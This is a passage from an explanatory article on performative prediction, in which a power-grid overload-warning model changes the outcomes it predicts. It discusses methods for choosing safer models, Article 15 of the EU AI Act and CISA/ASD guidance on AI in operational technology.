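Small changes to the model are enough to minimize the performative risk if it is convex. If it has several local minima, engineers may have to try models far from the current one, some of which will be much worse.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Meena Jagadeesan and others for ruling out some models without deploying them. From the log of a deployed model φ, engineers can calculate how any other model θ would have scored on the same data. Deploying θ would change that score by at most Lε‖θ − φ‖, where L limits how much moving a data point can change the loss. If θ's best possible score within that range is still worse than the score of a model already tried, the engineers can skip θ. With b = −0.1, a single log at the stable prediction of 0.273 is enough to rule out every prediction more than 10 points away. With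 b = −0.8, a log at the stable prediction rules out nothing, so the method saves the fewest trials when the feedback is strong.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of parameters grows. In the worst case with one parameter, the guaranteed average regret per deployment falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of deployments, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many deployments. With ten parameters, it can take a trillion times as many. A website might manage a thousandfold increase, but a control room that deploys a model every month could not.

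Regret also doesn't measure danger. If the engineers tried a prediction of 0.05 for a month, the line would overload about 68 more times than at the stable prediction. A month at 0.375 would prevent all of the roughly 122 overloads that occur at the stable prediction, but it would have higher regret because its squared error is slightly higher.

A safer search would try only predictions higher than the current one. Raising the prediction from 0.167 to 0.267 for a month would give an estimate of b with a typical error of about 0.17. If b is −0.8, the higher prediction would also prevent about 58 overloads. But operators would have to step in during 85 percent of the hours instead of 53 percent, and relieving this line so often could overload others.

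Engineers can also limit the harm without seeking the optimum. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) proposes using calibration data to adjust a trained model so that its expected loss stays within a set limit, even though its predictions change the outcomes. The choice of loss determines what this protects. Limiting the number of missed overloads could stop the average overload rate from rising, but limiting squared error would not.

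### What the EU requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once in use to remove the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. It describes these loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Developers must also ensure that any such loops are "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures".

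As adopted in 2024, the Act counts AI systems as high-risk if they are meant as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The control room's warning model would probably qualify, but a forecast used only for buying electricity might not. Air traffic isn't on this list. The EU has a separate regulation on aviation safety, which the same 2026 legislation amended, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

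That legislation, which came into force on July 27, 2026 according to the law firm Cooley (2026), also postponed the duty. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The trade association Leaseurope (2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products.

The control room's warning model doesn't learn by itself. Engineers replace it every month, and the article doesn't specify whether that counts as continuing to learn. The article also doesn't define "biased". The stable prediction of 16.7 percent equals the overload rate, so a developer could argue that it isn't biased, even though the line would overload in 30 percent of the hours without warnings. The article doesn't limit the strength of the feedback or require anyone to measure it either.

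Other parts of Article 15 may matter as much. High-risk systems must "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle, and a model that alternates between too many and too few warnings would have trouble doing so. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The first control-room model fitted its training log perfectly but was off by 24 percentage points once operators reacted to it, so the stated accuracy means little unless the developer measured it in use. Under the article, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could settle how to measure accuracy. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions and expect them to be difficult to put into practice.

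### Guidance for infrastructure operators

In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water plants. The document is non-binding advice.

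Much of the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC for infrastructure companies would help limit the harm from feedback. The agencies advise companies to test models in simulated environments before deployment, keep people involved in important decisions, and set thresholds for going back to systems without AI. They warn that staff may lose manual skills and recommend training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. They also want companies to log the inputs and outputs of AI systems with timestamps. These logs would contain the predictions that engineers need to estimate b. To simulate what would have happened without a warning, engineers would also need to know what operators did and why.

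The advice on retraining is harder to reconcile with performative prediction. The agencies tell companies to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data" to make them more precise and reduce false alarms. They attribute drift, the gradual loss of accuracy, to new data that the training data didn't represent and to changes in production processes. Neither explanation distinguishes changes the model caused from changes that came from outside. In the control room, retraining to reduce the first model's apparent false alarms would produce the second model, under which the line overloads in a quarter of the hours.

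The agencies' worked example has the same problem. In it, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25 percent. If the company succeeds, many of the failures it would need to train the next model will never happen. The example requires sensor readings and maintenance records but gives no method for labeling a generator that technicians repaired before it could fail.

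Access to data may also be a problem. Article 15 covers how developers build a system, but the company that runs the control room has the records of how its operators react. The agencies point out that such companies may not want vendors to train AI on their operational data, which can be sensitive. Without those records, a vendor couldn't measure the feedback, so the company would have to measure it or share at least the predictions, actions and outcomes.

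When Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote, the EU required each update of a medical risk score to be approved as a new score, while the United States was moving toward letting developers update a score without asking each time. They warn that the American approach could let the bias from naive updating go unnoticed. Repeated approval is slower and more expensive, but it provides a chance to test the new score on cases that the old one didn't influence. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend planning how to update a model before deploying it. For the control room, that would mean deciding on the holdout hours or the simulation while the engineers still have a log from before the screens.
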